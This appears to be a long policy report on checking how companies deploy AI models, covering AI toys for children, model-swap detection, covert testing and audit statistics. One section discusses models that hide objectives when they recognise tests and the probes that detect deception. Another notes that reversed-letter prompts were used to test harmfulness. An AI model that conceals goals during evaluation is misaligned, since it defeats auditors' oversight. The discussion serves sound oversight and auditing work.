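Some methods need less computation than full proofs but provide weaker evidence. *TOPLOC* takes a compact fingerprint of the values inside a model as it runs, and in tests it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Song objects that checking such fingerprints requires the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. A developer checking a cloud platform does have the weights, so fingerprints may suit it better than full proofs if customers agree to let it see the prompts.

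*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that records a model's run in about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier proof system, zkLLM. It replaces zkLLM's cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about the model, and its proofs are about 18 times larger than zkLLM's. The method in *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) added less than 1% to the running time of a Llama 2 model. Methods that add so little time could run on every reply, though a court or regulator might give more weight to a full proof.

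### What each method would catch in the tutoring app

The table leaves out the signed declaration, which would miss every change in it.

| What the company does | Developer or platform runs the filter | Attestation | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches off the age filter | Prevented, if the setting is locked | Caught | Missed, unless the proof covers the filter too |
| Edits the system instructions | Prevented, if the server accepts only the stored text | Caught, if the measurement includes them | Caught, if the commitment includes them |
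| Adds instructions to the child's message | Visible to anyone who examines the traffic | Missed, unless the approved software can tell them apart | Caught, if someone compares the message with what the child typed |
| Sends some questions to another model | Missed, apart from a drop in traffic | Missed, unless someone asks for a signed record of the reply | Caught, if someone asks for a proof of the reply |
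| Has a second model rewrite the reply | Missed | Caught only if someone compares the screen with the signed reply | Caught only if someone compares the screen with the proved reply |
| Records a child as an adult | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A second model is a particular problem because the company may have a good reason to use one, such as translating replies into Spanish or simplifying their wording. Suppose the approved model's reply advises an upset child to talk to a parent, but the second model, instructed to keep replies cheerful and short, removes that advice. The developer's records would still show the original reply with the advice included.

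The developer could sign each reply and require the child's app to display only signed text, but the tutoring company writes the app and could leave out the check. So someone has to use the tutor as a customer and compare what appears on the screen with the record. The contract can make honest mistakes less likely by requiring the company to declare any second model and to run the age filter after it, so that the filter checks the words the child will read.

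For a small tutoring company with no servers of its own, the developer or the platform should run the filter. Attestation makes more sense for the school district, which has good reason to keep the conversations to itself. A proof of inference would add little in either case unless somebody suspected the model had been swapped, because it wouldn't detect that the filter was missing.

### What approved software can still get wrong

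Attestation and proofs can confirm that the right software ran, but it can still produce a harmful reply. In the test by Schnabl and colleagues, the model running inside the protected environment gave toxic output for 2.4% of prompts, or about 12 of 500. The hardware would have signed those replies like any others. The signature is still useful because it lets a user prove to a regulator which model gave the reply and how that model scored in its audit.

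A filter that reads only text can also miss problems when the model can take actions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot told to visit three rooms, one of which turns out to be closed for a medical procedure. No check of the text could have found this, because the information wasn't available yet. The paper concludes that such systems need separate checks on the plan, the surroundings and each movement. A tutor that only writes replies mostly avoids the problem, but one that opens web pages for children needs a second check after each page loads.

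Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, go further and argue that tests of behaviour cannot establish some claims at all. A model that conceals a hidden objective whenever it recognises a test can give the same answers as a model without one, so an auditor cannot tell them apart, even with more tests of the same kind. They apply this to claims that a model has no hidden objectives, will not deceive people or lacks some catastrophic capability, and find that laws and policies increasingly call for evidence of such claims.

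They also make exceptions for measuring bias, robustness under specified conditions and narrow limits on what a model can do, where behavioural tests are often adequate. Tests can also establish that a model has a capability, since one demonstration is enough. Most of the tutor's conditions fall within these exceptions. A tester can estimate from a sample how often the tutor produces sexual content, and an ordinary age filter has no hidden objective.

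The argument is sound for a model that can recognise tests, but a model that cannot would have to hide its objective all the time and so could never act on it. Realistic tests therefore provide some evidence, though Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use.

They propose looking inside the model as well. One technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They concede that these techniques are not yet mature enough to be conclusive, and auditors rarely get the access to weights that probes require. An environment like the one Schnabl and colleagues built might let an auditor run a probe without seeing the weights. The developer and its auditors would still have to check claims of this kind. A tutoring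 company could not, so the developer should not ask it to sign a statement that the model has no hidden objectives.

### Cost, lock-in and power

Deployers will object to the cost, but their case against upstream filters is weak because the developer or platform is already running the model. Attestation slows suitable GPUs only slightly, but Schnabl and colleagues complain of poor documentation and a lack of easy-to-use software libraries, which would hurt small firms most. Developers could help by supplying a ready-made package with the filter and measurements built in.

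The cost of proofs is harder to justify. Running the model for the tutor's 10,000 daily requests would cost about $13 to $16 by Solberg's figures, so even $6.40 a day for proofs would add 40% to 50%. The chance of catching a violation depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of requests, so a service with a million requests a day could make the same 100 checks while adding little to its total costs. A small deployer could lower its daily cost by spreading its 100 checks over a month.

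Lock-in is a more serious worry for deployers that do what the developer asks. If the developer stores the instructions, runs the filter and approves each update, a deployer that moves to a competitor has to rebuild and retest its product. FoloToy's quick switch to a ByteDance service suggests that moving is easy for now, but stricter controls would make it harder. The contract should at least let a deployer take its instructions, test scripts and results when it leaves. Deployers can also avoid depending on one chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose whose signature to trust, though a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model.

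Upstream control also gives developers power over other companies' products. USAC, which runs the National Verifier, doesn't sell phone service, but an AI developer might sell its own homework tutor. The developer could then set a stricter filter for a rival or take weeks to approve the rival's updates. Publishing the filter's rules and applying them to the developer's own products would make unequal treatment easier to spot. An independent body could keep the list of approved versions.

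Governments may want to use the same controls. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), one use Anthropic gives for FlashProve is letting regulators make sure that companies serve only approved models. Whether that is welcome depends on who approves the models. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, an issue of the newsletter The Batch, reports that a move by the US government showed other countries, including allies, how suddenly they could lose access to American models, and that many of them began discussing how to secure alternatives.

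Attestation concentrates less power than an upstream filter, because the deployer keeps the machines and the conversations. But the developer could still withhold the key to the model the next time a machine restarts. A school district that depends on the tutor could ask for an independent company to hold the key and release it to any machine that passes the comparison with the approved list. The developer would then have to change the list to cut the district off, and the contract could require the developer to give notice and a reason first.

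## Testing deployed products without warning

Technical controls don't cover what reaches the customer, so someone has to buy the product and use it to find out what a child reads or hears. In a *covert test*, the tester does this as an ordinary customer, without telling the company. GAO tested Lifeline this way by submitting fake applications to 19 carriers, 12 of which approved them.

For an AI product, the procedure has six steps:

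1. **Choose products by how companies advertise them.** In November 2026, a coalition of child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Daily Voice reports that many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while showing an age setting of 16 to 18. A tester who searched by age would miss those toys.
2. **Buy the product as anyone would.** Use a shop or the public sign-up page, with a name and payment card that the company can't connect to the developer.
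3. **Run a fixed set of prompts.** Results are only comparable if every product gets the same questions.
4. **Compare the replies with a reference.** The developer can run the same prompts on its own copy of the model, with the required settings on.
5. **Repeat the test.** AI products often answer the same question differently, and the company can change the product at any time.
6. **Keep the evidence.** The company may dispute the result, so save recordings with the date, the product's version and its settings.

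### What testers found in AI toys

In the 2025 toy tests by Murray and colleagues, some conversations were brief and others lasted ten minutes to an hour. When the testers raised sex, drugs or violence early in a conversation, all three working toys tended to dodge the question or send the child to an adult. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that it took persistent but simple prompting to get FoloToy's bear, Kumma, to explain sexual fetishes in detail. A tester who asked only one question might therefore have passed the bear.

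Some faults appear only when the tester uses the toy as a child would, and typing questions into the underlying model would miss them. Miko 3, a small robot, sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it explained how players in the game taunt each other.

The tester also has to record the toy's settings. Kumma gave its especially detailed instructions for lighting a match while set to use a model from Mistral, a French developer, rather than one from OpenAI.

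Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu. Researchers set up child accounts with ages from 6 to 13, asked prepared questions and played freely with the toys. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children, including risky advice and unsafe role-play. In Common Sense Media's survey, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. Comparing the two figures, the organization concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report.

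But the 27% is a share of replies, some of them to questions about sensitive topics, while the 4% is a share of parents. A better reason to doubt the 4% is that another 33% of these parents weren't sure what the toy had said.

PIRG has also tested the developers. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, PIRG researchers signed up for developer access at five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. A developer could test its resellers the same way, by applying as a toymaker and checking whether they ask if the product is for children.

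### FoloToy after the test

OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings, and did not disclose the terms, according to the December 2025 article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. By then PIRG had retested Kumma, FoloToy's bear, and reported that it no longer taught children how to light matches or talked about kinks. In PIRG's 2026 test, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats.

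Alilo, which makes a talking bunny, also did badly in PIRG's tests in 2025. The company told NBC News that December that it was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny failed again in 2026. Two toys are too few to show whether OpenAI's suspension caused the difference between them, and FoloToy also changed its models and stopped selling the bear for a while.

PIRG's retests showed how the bear behaves, but not whose model it runs. OpenAI could have covertly tested FoloToy's claim to offer GPT-5.1 by buying a bear, selecting GPT-5.1, saying an unusual sentence to it, and searching OpenAI's own traffic for that sentence. A match would have identified the account behind the bear, even if the account was under another name. Without a match, the bear was probably using another company's model, a downloaded one, or a cloud platform whose traffic OpenAI cannot see. The search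 would also have failed if the toy's speech recognition got the sentence wrong, or if OpenAI had promised that customer not to scan its traffic.

Retailers have also acted on the tests. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG's 2026 report had flagged. Amazon then removed more toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) cites a list, from the advocacy group Fairplay, of brands whose toys Amazon removed, which includes Miko as well as Alilo. Miko says that PIRG's 2026 report named it as the platform with the most consistent guardrails.

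Amazon may have had good reasons, such as privacy, to remove toys that converse well. But if shops drop the best performers along with the worst, toymakers have less reason to improve. Amazon's new pre-approval process could restore that incentive if toys that pass a test can go back on sale. Whatever Amazon does, toymakers will have fewer places to sell from early 2027, when temporary bans on certain AI chatbot toys for children take effect in California and New York.

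### Checking which model replies

A developer may also want to know whether a deployer uses the model it claims to use. Asking the chatbot is unreliable, since the deployer can instruct it to give any name. Statistical tests instead compare the chatbot's replies with those of the claimed model.

A single reply proves little because the same model can word an answer in many ways. The tester therefore collects several replies to each prompt from the product, and several more from a *reference*, a copy of the model that the tester trusts. This is a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two collections plausibly came from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, based theirs on a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

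MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

P is the reference, and p and p′ are two of its replies to the same prompt. Q is the product, and q and q′ are two of its replies to that prompt. The function k scores how similar two replies are, and E means the average over many pairs. In the version that worked best, k counts the positions where two replies have the same token or character.

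Suppose two replies from the reference match at 30% of positions on average, as do two replies from the product. If a reply from one also matches a reply from the other at 30% of positions on average, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0, and the test detects no difference. If they match at only 18%, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.24.

Even identical models will show some gap by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a gap to expect. One way to find out is to mix all the replies, split them at random into two groups and calculate the gap again. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and concludes that the product differs from the reference if fewer than 50 of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one. About 5% of products that run the same model as the reference will fail this test.

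Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt. The test typically detected 77.4% of cases in which they had compressed the model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its text. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. Even a harder version of the test, which compared characters, detected every swap except some between members of the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters.

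They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than $1 on each. Eleven failed, whereas one or two would have failed by chance if all 31 had served Meta's models unchanged. The outputs of a few services differed more from those of Meta's model than a different model's outputs would have. The test cannot show whether the differences were deliberate.

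Repeating a prompt ten times might attract a deployer's attention. *DiFR* describes a later test, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), that needs only one reply per prompt from the product. The tester generates about 100 replies to the same prompt with the reference model, then ranks the product's reply among them by the probabilities that model assigns. If the product runs the reference model, its ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. A developer can run this test easily because it has its own model's probabilities.

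### Resellers that supply a different model

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested three of these services in depth, with eight models each. They did not contact the services, since a warning might have changed the results.

For the main test, they used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest model was not the one advertised. In three more, it was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official version's. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weights model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for it.

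Zhang and colleagues also checked the tests on six services they had built, three honest and three with swapped models. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. The two-sample test from Gao and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. If LLMmap's error rate were the same in the real market, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest cases on average, so chance errors at that rate cannot explain 11 flags.

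In four of the 11, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These cases are puzzling because a reseller has little to gain from supplying a better model than the customer ordered. The reseller may have misrouted the requests, or LLMmap may have failed to distinguish two similar models.

A developer that checks only a model's identity can miss a drop in its performance. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions got about 37% right on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money.

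The resold models sometimes behaved less dangerously than the original. When the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing the letters, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on a scale of harmfulness and the resold versions scored about 0.67. This may be because a model that reasons less is worse at reading reversed text. So the developer should test the safety settings directly, with prompts that the filter ought to block.

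A developer can also use the unusual-sentence method on resellers. If it buys access from one, sends the sentence, and finds it in its own traffic, the account it came from is one the reseller uses. A large proxy network would soon replace that account, but repeated purchases could show which accounts belong to the same network.

### When an honest deployer fails

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weights Kimi models, tests companies that host its models. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the original test, which sends a set of Moonshot's prompts to a company's service and checks whether the model calls outside tools, such as a search function, at the same points and in the same form as on Moonshot's own service.

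Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader version that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6. Its six checks include reading images, solving long mathematics problems and writing software. Running them one after another took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also planned a public leaderboard, which would put pressure on companies that have no contract with the company.

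Many bad results had innocent causes. Moonshot found that a significant portion of the odd scores users reported came from wrong *decoding settings*, which control how the software picks each next word. It responded by locking two of those settings on its own service. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, traces compatibility problems to old versions of Kimi's chat template. This file arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. A company could fail because it had downloaded the model before Moonshot corrected the file.

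The verifier is useful for finding such mistakes but is a poor way to catch cheating. Moonshot publishes most of the test, so a dishonest company could recognise the prompts and give them special treatment. None of the six checks covers safety settings.

Legitimate differences between deployments of the same model can also cause errors in the more general identity tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists several that companies rarely document, including the system instructions and the *temperature*, which sets how random the replies are. A tester who compares a product with only one version of the model may mistake any of these differences for a sign that the company has swapped in another model.

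*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured how often its own method mistakes a settings change for a model swap, using 80 samples. The method flagged 78% of swaps and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had only been switched between its lowest and highest reasoning effort. A deployer might lower reasoning effort simply because children won't wait 20 seconds for a toy bear to answer.

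The developer can avoid many of these false alarms by running the reference with the deployer's approved instructions and declared settings. If the deployer may choose among several settings, the developer should run the reference with each and flag the product only if it differs from all of them. This will miss some swaps, because a different model can pass by matching the reference under any one of the settings.

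### How many flags are false

Suppose a developer checks which deployers have removed a filter by sending each product 50 prompts that the filter should block. A compliant product wrongly answers 1% of such prompts, while a product without the filter answers 10%, because the model itself still refuses the rest. The developer flags any product that answers three or more of the 50.

A compliant product has a 60.5% chance of answering none of the 50, a 30.6% chance of answering one and a 7.6% chance of answering two. That leaves about 1.4% for three or more, so the test flags about one compliant product in 72. The same calculation for a product without the filter gives about 89%. (A toy for small children needs a stricter standard, such as the 600 conversations without a failure suggested earlier.)

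Even a 1.4% error rate can produce many errors, because most deployers are compliant and each compliant deployer is a chance to make one. The table applies the test to 2,000 deployers.

| | If 5% violate | If 1% violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violators | 100 | 20 |
| Compliant deployers | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Violators flagged | 89 | 18 |
| Compliant deployers flagged | 26 | 27 |
| Share of flags that are false | About 23% | About 60% |

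If 1% of deployers violate the rule, a developer that suspended every flagged deployer would suspend 18 guilty companies and 27 innocent ones. If 5% violate it, nearly a quarter of the suspensions would still be mistakes.

A second test would fix most of this. The developer could send each flagged product 200 new prompts and act only if the product answers eight or more. About 0.1% of compliant products would fail that test, so probably none of the 27 would. More than 99.9% of products without the filter would fail, so the developer would still catch nearly all the violators it had flagged. If 1% of products violate, the second round takes about 9,000 prompts, compared with 100,000 for the first.

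The second round needs new prompts. A compliant product might have failed the first round because its filter doesn't recognise a particular slang word, and it would fail the same prompts again. Someone should also read the failed replies, since the grading program may have marked them wrongly.

The developer won't know in advance how many deployers violate the rule, but it can estimate this from the first round. If the test flags 80 of the 2,000 deployers, about 60 of the 2,000 are probably violators, because the test would flag about 53 of 60 violators and about 27 of the 1,940 compliant deployers by mistake.

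Frequent testing also adds false alarms. A compliant deployer that takes the 50-prompt test every month has about a 15% chance of failing at least once in a year, so a single failure in 12 tests is weak evidence against a deployer.

### Products that behave differently for testers

All these calculations assume that the tester gets the same treatment as other customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might recognise test questions and answer them with the right model. The provider could also switch at random between the right model and a cheaper one, which is harder to detect because many of the answers the tester sees do come from the right model.

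A deployer can use the same trick with a filter. If it switches the filter off for one conversation in five, its product answers 2.8% of the test prompts on average, instead of the 10% it would answer with the filter always off. The 50-prompt test would then catch it only about 16% of the time. If the developer used 500 prompts and flagged products with 11 or more failures, it would catch about 83% of such deployers and wrongly flag about 1.3% of compliant ones. These figures assume that each prompt starts a new conversation. If the tester asked all the questions in one conversation, the filter might be on throughout.

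To avoid recognition, the tester can keep a large private collection of prompts, draw a different selection for each round and retire any that become public. This makes it harder to compare products tested in different rounds, so a few prompts should stay the same in every round. The tester should also spread the questions over several days and accounts and mix them with ordinary ones, because 50 questions in a row about drugs would look like a test to the company running a homework tutor.

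A deployer that behaves honestly during the test may change the product the next day. FoloToy said that it improved Kumma's safety rules through its cloud-based system, so it could also loosen them remotely on bears it had already sold. Zhang and colleagues note that passing their checks is little evidence of how a service will handle later requests, and they recommend running a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests. Four of the 17 services they found had closed by the time they published, so a developer that waits a year to retest may be too late to penalise the deployer.

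### Terms that forbid testing

A product's terms of service may forbid automated questions, false account details or publishing test results. Covert testers can easily break such terms. For example, an adult who sets up an account as a 6-year-old enters a false age, even if that is the only way to see what the product would tell a 6-year-old.

A contract that allows covert tests protects the developer, but PIRG and other outside groups have no such contract. They could lose their accounts or receive a lawyer's letter, which might be enough to stop a small organisation from publishing. The developer could protect them by forbidding deployers to ban good-faith safety tests, and by using a flow-down clause to extend that rule to resellers' customers. Deployers could still prohibit tests that overload their servers or expose other users' data.

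The developer's own safeguards can interfere with a test. Fifty forbidden questions look like abuse and could trigger an automatic ban, which would end the test and perhaps alert the deployer. The questions also reach the developer through the deployer's account, where they could count against a company that has done nothing wrong. The developer's testing team therefore needs a private list of its test accounts and times so that it can remove those questions from the deployer's record afterwards.

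## Finding violators through usage records and audits

In a covert test, an investigator has to buy and talk to one product at a time. Records already exist for every company, so an investigator can compare thousands of companies at once and test only those whose records look odd. In 2023 the FCC's Inspector General compared carriers' records and found dozens of carriers that were probably claiming subsidies for internet service nobody used.

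### Carriers that kept nearly all their customers

The Affordable Connectivity Program had a usage rule much like Lifeline's. Carriers that provided the service for free had to remove subscribers who stopped using it, but did not have to report usage when they claimed the subsidy each month. The Inspector General's staff therefore looked at how many subscribers each carrier removed.

Telecompetitor's *FCC Watchdog* reports that five mobile carriers, considered broadly representative and each with at least 10,000 subscribers, had removed between 28.8% and 39.4% of their subscribers. Non-use typically accounted for nearly half of the removals. Five other carriers had removed only 0.9% to 2.6%. The smallest of those five had about 18,000 subscribers and one had more than a million, so chance cannot explain the difference.

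Typical carriers removed at least 14% of their subscribers for reasons other than non-use, presumably because people switched carriers or no longer qualified. So even a carrier whose customers all used the service should have removed far more than 2.6%. The Inspector General warned that such low figures could also be a sign of other violations.

If a carrier with a million subscribers failed to remove the 14% it should have dropped for non-use, it could claim up to $4.2 million a month for people who weren't using the service.

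The comparison grew out of an investigation of a single carrier. Investigators sent it a warning letter and asked it to explain its claims data. The carrier then disclosed improper claims and repaid $49.4 million, according to the FCC Office of Inspector General's *FCC Inspector General Announces Major ACP Provider Voluntarily Repaid Nearly $50 Million* (2023). The repayment was about a third of what the program had paid the carrier between June 2021 and July 2022, and $44.5 million of it was for households that were not using the service. A letter costs far less than an audit, but this one probably worked because the Inspector General could refer the carrier for prosecution.

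The FCC referred the wider problem to its Enforcement Bureau and told USAC to build the Inspector General's method into its own monitoring. Even so, FCC OIG reported in March 2025 that significant violations of the usage rules continued. A carrier that knows the normal removal rate can evade the method by removing enough idle customers to match that rate and continuing to claim for the rest. Usage records would expose that carrier, and the Inspector General wants carriers to submit them with every claim. The FCC replied that this would need a formal rule change and asked the Inspector General to close the recommendation.

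### Suspiciously clean AI products

An AI developer can use the same method with any event that an honest deployer should see occasionally. For example, the age filter on the homework tutor for children aged 10 to 14 should block some replies, because some children will ask rude questions. If the filter blocks two replies per 1,000 conversations in similar products, a tutor with 10,000 conversations a day should have about 600 blocked replies a month.

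If it has none, the company may have found a way around the filter, or it may be sending awkward questions to another model. It may also be screening the children's messages before they reach the developer, which is good practice. So the developer should ask for an explanation before suspending anyone.

The method doesn't work well for small products. A tutor with 500 conversations a month should have about one blocked reply, but it has a 37% chance of having none even if the filter works perfectly. That chance falls to 5% at about 1,500 conversations.

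Other records can be suspicious in similar ways. The table gives examples for the tutor.

| Record | What the developer would expect | What would look odd | A possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked replies | A few per 1,000 conversations | Almost none | The company screens messages first |
| Complaints | Some every month | None from thousands of families | Parents complain to the school instead |
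| System instructions | Changes when the product changes | The tutor behaves differently, but the instructions on file are the same | The developer updated the model |
| Traffic by hour | A peak after school and very little at 3 a.m. | Steady traffic day and night | Customers in several time zones |
| Recorded ages | Mostly 10 to 14 | Mostly adults | Parents opened the accounts in their own names |
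| Requests per customer | Roughly steady during term | A sharp fall while sales grow | Many buyers tried the tutor once and gave up |

The recorded ages are particularly useful because none of the technical controls would detect that a company had recorded children as adults. If 90% of the users of a children's tutor are recorded as adults, the developer has good reason to look more closely.

The developer has to compare each product with similar ones. A tool that summarises sales reports might go a year without a blocked reply, while a chatbot for crime novelists might have dozens a day. This is another reason for the register to record what each product does and who uses it. Without that information, the developer would compare the tutor with the average of all its customers, and a tutor without a filter might look the same as an accounting tool that rarely has anything to block.

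An odd record justifies a letter and a covert test, but not a penalty, because with 2,000 deployers and six records for each, some honest deployers will have odd records every month.

### What developers and cloud platforms record

Developers and cloud platforms already have some of the necessary data, because they monitor their customers for abuse. How much they store depends on the platform, the model and the customer.

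Google Cloud runs automated classifiers on its customers' requests. If a classifier flags something, Google may store the prompts, and its employees may read them and ask the customer to explain. Microsoft looks for repeated signs of abuse and may then review a sample of the customer's prompts and replies, normally using an AI model, with human reviewers if necessary. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes similar checks on Amazon's platform. The table shows what these companies store, according to Google's documentation as of August 2026, Amazon's as of October 2026 and Microsoft's most recent revision, from October 2025.

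| Platform and models | What it stores to detect abuse | Who can avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, most models | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement, automatically; others if Google approves |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos | All prompts and replies, for up to 30 days | Possibly nobody |
| Amazon, OpenAI's models except those with open weights | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Eligible customers who ask |
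| Amazon, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Eligible customers, until the end of 2026 |
| Microsoft, OpenAI's models and some others | Prompts and replies selected for human review | Customers whom Microsoft approves |

The developer often cannot see this data. Amazon does not share what it stores with the companies that made the models, and Microsoft says customers' prompts and replies are not available to OpenAI. But Google requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to share the stored data with Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore examine a toymaker's Claude Fable 5 conversations if the toymaker bought access through Google, but would have to rely on Amazon if the toymaker bought access there.

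Anthropic changed its own rules twice in 2026. It began storing customers' data for 30 days when it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that detection works only if the company can store data and connect it "across time and accounts". This is plausible because one proxy network spread its requests over more than 20,000 Claude accounts.

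Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic gave way less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It now temporarily lets eligible organisations use the Fable models without data retention for their own internal business applications. They are then supposed to move to a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. A company selling a talking toy to the public would presumably not qualify for the temporary exemption, because the toy is not an internal application. OpenAI has also announced a system for monitoring customers without keeping their prompts and replies.

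Customers may still be monitored even if their conversations aren't stored. Microsoft may still run automated checks on these customers, though it has acknowledged that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. When Anthropic agrees not to store a customer's conversations, it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A developer could use those results to find a product with suspiciously few flags, but it would need the conversations or a covert test to find out what was wrong.

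The platforms describe these systems as ways of finding signs of abuse. A search for accounts with many flags would miss a deployer that sends its worst questions to another model, because the deployer's account would have hardly any. Listing the accounts with unusually few flags as well would take little extra work.

The exemptions also depend more on a customer's contract and privacy needs than on who uses its product. For example, large companies are probably more likely to have negotiated a master agreement with Google. Many of them may be low-risk, but Sprint's $200 million Lifeline settlement is a reason not to assume that they are. A developer could instead exempt individual products, so that a bank could keep its internal documents private without getting an exemption for a chatbot it offers to teenagers.

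### USAC's audits and payment reviews

USAC also checks companies by examining their documents. In an audit, USAC or an outside firm determines whether a company followed the rules, and USAC can recover any overpayment. In a payment review, USAC tests a sample of individual payments to estimate how much of a program's money it pays out improperly. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, USAC completed 128 audits and tested about 375 payments that year across all its programs.

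The audits are slow. USAC's *Audit Committee Briefing Book* (2026) lists 269 audits in process on July 1, 2026, including 57 of Lifeline participants. At the 2025 pace, USAC would need more than two years to finish them even if it started no others. It had begun 103 of the 269 more than 18 months earlier. Only one of those was waiting on the audited company, while 55 were with USAC and 47 with the FCC.

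A two-year audit is of limited use against a deployer that can change its product overnight. An AI audit would have to finish in weeks, which is feasible if the contract already specifies which records the deployer keeps and in what format.

Each year, the payment reviews produce an estimate for Lifeline that covers payments from the previous calendar year. The figures below come from *Universal Service Fund*, the FCC's published payment accuracy results for the program.

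| Fiscal year | Share of money paid improperly or impossible to confirm | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.9% | ±4.0 points |
| 2022 | 6.1% | ±3.6 points |
| 2023 | 2.2% | ±1.1 points |
| 2024 | 6.0% | ±2.8 points |
| 2025 | 9.1% | ±7.4 points |

The improvement between 2021 and 2023 is far larger than the margins of error. It followed the National Verifier's introduction in almost every state, which may explain part of it. But the FCC also suspended some of its renewal and usage rules during the pandemic, so carriers could not violate those rules while they were suspended.

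The true rate for 2025 is much less clear. It could be anywhere from about 1.7% to 16.5%, or between $14 million and $137 million of the $830 million Lifeline paid out. The rate may have nearly tripled since 2024 or fallen by more than two-thirds. USAC is reviewing 240 Lifeline payments for the next estimate.

### How many deployers to audit

A developer with 2,000 deployers cannot audit them all. If it chooses which ones to audit at random, a simple formula gives the number of audits it needs for a good chance of finding at least one violator.

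Suppose a share p of deployers break a rule. A deployer picked at random is compliant with probability 1 − p, and n deployers picked this way are all compliant with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one violator, the developer needs to bring that probability down to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The developer needs 59 audits if 5% of deployers violate the rule, and 299 if 1% do. The number of deployers makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. With exactly 20 violators among 2,000 deployers, for example, about 277 audits would be enough.

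The formula holds only if auditors recognise every violator they examine. If they miss 40% of them, a violation rate of 5% looks like 3%, and the developer needs 99 audits instead of 59. A developer that relies on documents alone should probably allow for a miss rate at least that high, since a deployer that removed the filter can also forge the log.

Finding a violator is much easier than estimating how many there are. If 5% of deployers violate the rule, 59 audits will find about three violators on average. But a developer that finds three in 59 can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 1% and 14%, or between about 20 and 280 of its 2,000 deployers. It could deal with 20 violators individually, but 280 would suggest that the rule is unclear or that many deployers don't take it seriously.

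Finding no violators in 59 audits suggests that the rate is below 5%, but there could still be nearly 100 violators. To measure a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, the developer would have to audit about 370 of the 2,000.

*Risk-based selection* finds more violators with the same number of audits. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 deployers have odd records or sell to children, and 60 of them violate the rule, compared with 40 of the other 1,800. If the developer spends its 59 audits on the high-risk group, it will catch about 18 violators, compared with about three if it picks deployers at random.

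The audit results would overstate how many deployers break the rule. About 30% of the audited companies would fail, although only 5% of all deployers are violators. The 40 violators in the low-risk group would never face an audit. They might realize this, and other companies might copy whatever kept them off the list.

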